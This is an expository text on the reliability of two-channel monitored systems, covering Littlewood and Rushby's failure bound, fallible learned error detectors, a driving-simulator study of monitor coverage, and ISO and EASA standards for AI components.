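Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed an argument for the safety of monitored systems, starting from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, but it was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands, the occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

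Call the complex system channel A and the simple one channel B. Channel B is *perfect* if its design never causes a dangerous failure, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The bound then follows in four steps:

1. If A works, the system is safe. If A fails and B is perfect, B makes the system safe.
2. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
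3. In that case, assume the worst, which is that B always fails when A does.
4. B's design is either perfect or not, and this doesn't change from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, B's imperfection gives no information about whether A fails on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The result is

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The evidence for B can come from formal proofs and close inspection, which are feasible because B is simple.

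Engineers can't multiply two failure rates in the same way, because separately developed programs did not fail independently in experiments that Littlewood and Rushby cite. One reason is that some inputs are hard for any program. Step 4 avoids this problem because a perfect channel handles the hard inputs too. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) compare Step 4 to drawing balls from two urns. One urn holds all possible demands, and the other holds all the programs that B's developers might have written. If the share of bad balls in each urn is known, a draw from one doesn't affect a draw from the other.

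### Doubts about both channels

In practice, assessors have to estimate p_A and p_B, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails a test, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make B less trustworthy. Suppose an assessor thinks that either both probabilities are 1% or both are 9%, and that the two cases are equally likely. Multiplying the average probabilities, 5% each, gives 0.25%. But the average of the two possible products, 0.01% and 0.81%, is 0.41%.

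Littlewood and Rushby put such shared doubts into a separate probability C, the chance that one cause defeats both channels. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates without common causes. With C at one in 100,000, P_A at one in 1,000 and P_B at one in 100, the result is about two in 100,000. Improving both channels to one in 10,000 would reduce their product to one in 100 million, but the total would stay just above one in 100,000 because of C.

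Later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo doesn't need C. If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below one in 100 million. This holds however the two beliefs depend on each other, because the chance that at least one claim is false is at most 5% plus 10%. A 15% doubt is large for a claim about such rare failures.

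Tests alone also give weak support for perfection. Zhao and colleagues point out that a long run without failures may mean that a program is perfect or only that it fails extremely rarely. They therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability below a small number ε. If p_B is now the probability that B isn't quasi-perfect, the bound is

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

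For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, an ε of one in 10,000 gives a 99% chance that B never fails. But that ε raises the bound from one in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000 with the earlier values of p_A and p_B. Engineers who need a stronger claim must show that ε is much smaller.

### Perfect checks of an imperfect property

A runway detector works continuously, unlike a reactor's protection system, which acts only on demand. For a continuously operating monitored system, Littlewood and Rushby show that the rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most the main channel's failure rate times p_B, plus a term for shared parts such as sensors. Aviation guidelines already used a similar idea in 2012, allowing a system that needed Level A, the highest level of assurance, to combine a Level C main channel with a Level A monitor.

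The risk from the monitor's false alarms is harder to justify because a reliable main channel does not prevent them. If a false alarm is dangerous, the chance that the monitor is imperfect may have to be as low as one in a million, or testing may have to provide strong evidence that it rarely raises false alarms.

A monitor can also check its written property perfectly even though that property is a poor sign of danger. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft had stalled and was actually rolling that fast. The monitor worked as designed, but it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments during the recovery.

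In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored fuel levels, but the warning system ignored that computer's alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby argue that monitoring the distribution of fuel between the tanks would have given an earlier warning with few false alarms.

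How well a property matches the danger varies from case to case, so they treat the match as a matter of reliability, not perfection. For the runway detector, a program could check the landing cone perfectly and still accept a box around a taxiway. It is certainly imperfect as a monitor for that error, so p_B is 1 and the bound is just the network's own failure rate.

### Two channels that both make mistakes

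A learned error detector can't use the bound either. Tests have already shown that it misses some errors, so p_B is 1. Engineers need a different formula for two fallible channels. If q_A and q_B are their failure rates, the chance that both fail is

q_A × q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here θ_A(x), the difficulty of input x for channel A, is the probability that a channel developed in the same way as A fails on x, and θ_B(x) is the same for B. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other.

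Suppose both channels fail only within the same hardest tenth of inputs, where each fails independently on a tenth of the cases. Each channel then fails on 1% of all inputs, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both fail on 0.01%. The true figure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, which is ten times as high. The table shows how the result changes when the two channels' hardest tenths overlap less.

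| Share of all inputs that are hard for both | Both channels fail | Covariance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| 1%, as expected by chance | 0.01% | 0 |
| None | 0 | −0.01% |

Engineers usually don't know how difficult each input is, but they can count how often two finished channels fail together on labelled data. In Cao and colleagues' driving data, the covariance between the camera and lidar detectors' misses was about 10 percentage points.

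The failures shared by a network and its error detector are the network errors that the detector accepts, and these make up the residual hazard. Engineers can estimate it by multiplying the network's error rate on ordinary images by the detector's miss rate on a collection of the network's errors. If these rates are 1% and 10%, the residual hazard is 0.1%. The multiplication is valid if the collected errors are representative, because the miss rate counts only inputs that this network gets wrong. It is no longer valid once the network changes.

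### Reducing the overlap

An input that is hard for one type of sensor may be easier for another. Nuclear plants often use channels that measure different quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow rate. Darkness affects a camera much more than a lidar, although distant objects are hard for both. The software that processes sensor data can still be a shared weakness. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident that resulted from a poor method of removing spikes from sensor data, in software that had no diverse backup.

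Training two networks on different data can prevent them from having the same gaps. If one data set has no snow-covered runways, the other may have some. Using different architectures on the same data may help less, since Han and Zhang's error detectors carried over well from one architecture to another.

Separate teams are less likely to make the same programming mistake, but they can inherit the same mistake from the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that diversity often brings considerable benefits on average, but that the average can't be used to work out how much a particular system gains. Airbus aircraft use diverse software in their safety-critical flight controls, and those controls had apparently had no critical failures, but Zhao and colleagues note that this record could also be due to the high quality of each channel.

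### A better controller in a less safe car

Training a neural network further can increase the share of its failures that a monitor misses. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this in a driving simulator (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022). They trained a neural network to control a car and saved a copy at each of five stages of training. A separate monitor used lidar and conventional software to estimate the distance and relative speed of obstacles, and braked if a collision seemed imminent.

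Each of the five controllers drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips, four traffic levels and four random variations. A drive ended at the destination or at the first crash. The researchers then repeated the drives with the monitor and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. They defined its *coverage* as the share of crashes that it prevented. (This is not the coverage of a risk-coverage curve.)

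The table compares the second controller with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Monitor's coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

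At every traffic level, the fifth controller was safer on its own, but the car with the monitor was less safe. With twice as many vehicles, the controller alone crashed 26% less often, while the monitored car crashed 18% more often. Most of the crashes that training removed were ones the monitor could have prevented, so the share of the controller's crashes that the monitor couldn't prevent rose from 25% to 40%.

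If engineers had assumed that the monitor's coverage stayed the same, they would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth controller. The actual figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low.

These cars crashed far more often than real cars would be allowed to, and false alarms could not cause accidents in the test. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. The monitored car was also safer with the fifth controller than with the first at every traffic level, so training helped overall.

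The monitor contained no learned component, yet it failed to prevent between 24% and 46% of the crashes. A monitor's simplicity is therefore not enough to justify using the bound that assumes a perfect monitor. A monitor that could prevent every crash would do so with any controller, so after updating the controller, engineers would only need to re-estimate p_A.

### Testing again after each update

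Engineers have to retest an imperfect monitor and the learned component together whenever either changes. Terrosi and colleagues call this much more onerous than testing the two separately. Recordings of the old controller aren't enough to test a new one, because the new controller drives differently and gets into different situations.

The same problem can affect the runway detector. Suppose retraining halves the network's error rate from 1% to 0.5%, but the error detector's recall falls from 90% to 70%. The residual hazard then rises from 0.10% to 0.15%. To discover this, engineers also need about 20,000 labelled images instead of 10,000 to collect 100 errors.

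### Standards for road vehicles

Car standards distinguish between a system that malfunctions and one that works as designed but doesn't perform well enough. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, but not their nominal performance, which is how well they do their job when nothing is faulty. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft for the next edition, keeps this exclusion.

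ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions but the intended function is insufficient or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Developers have to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, test the known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. The Uber car in Tempe reported no sensor or system failure, so its repeated misclassification of the pedestrian is the kind of problem the standard addresses.

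ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers both kinds of problem in AI components. It describes properties that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It concentrates on machine learning in general and doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

| Document | Example in a pedestrian detector | Status in December 2026 |
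|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A flipped memory bit makes the network miss a pedestrian | 2018 edition current; draft of Part 8 in a 12-week ballot since 14 October |
| ISO 21448 | An undamaged network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Either of these | Published in December 2024; due for revision |

A learned error detector in a car can fail because its processor malfunctions, but it can also miss errors when the processor works perfectly. A watchdog and error-correcting memory help with the first problem, but only tests on the network's errors can show how serious the second is.

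### European aviation guidance

European aviation has guidance for learned components, but EASA is still working on the rules. In November 2025, it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which responds to the European Union's AI Act and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

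In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed Issue 03 of its *Concept Paper*, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and advanced automation.

According to *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025), the guidance has two main monitoring requirements. The system must supervise environmental conditions during operation, and developers must check that these conditions match the training distribution.

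Developers also have to show that they have covered the whole operating domain without critical gaps. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain that this is difficult with existing methods when a domain has many parameters. The landing cone has six parameters, and dividing each into ten intervals gives a million combinations. The roughly 7,800 synthetic images that Dario and colleagues found inside the cone could cover at most 0.8% of them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that developers have only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into requirements for its learned component.

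Monitoring operating conditions and inputs also leaves many errors undetected. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, the domain rules and the input test together rejected about 35% of the images but caught only 37% of the network's errors. A developer who installed both would still need evidence about the network's mistakes on familiar images inside the operating domain.
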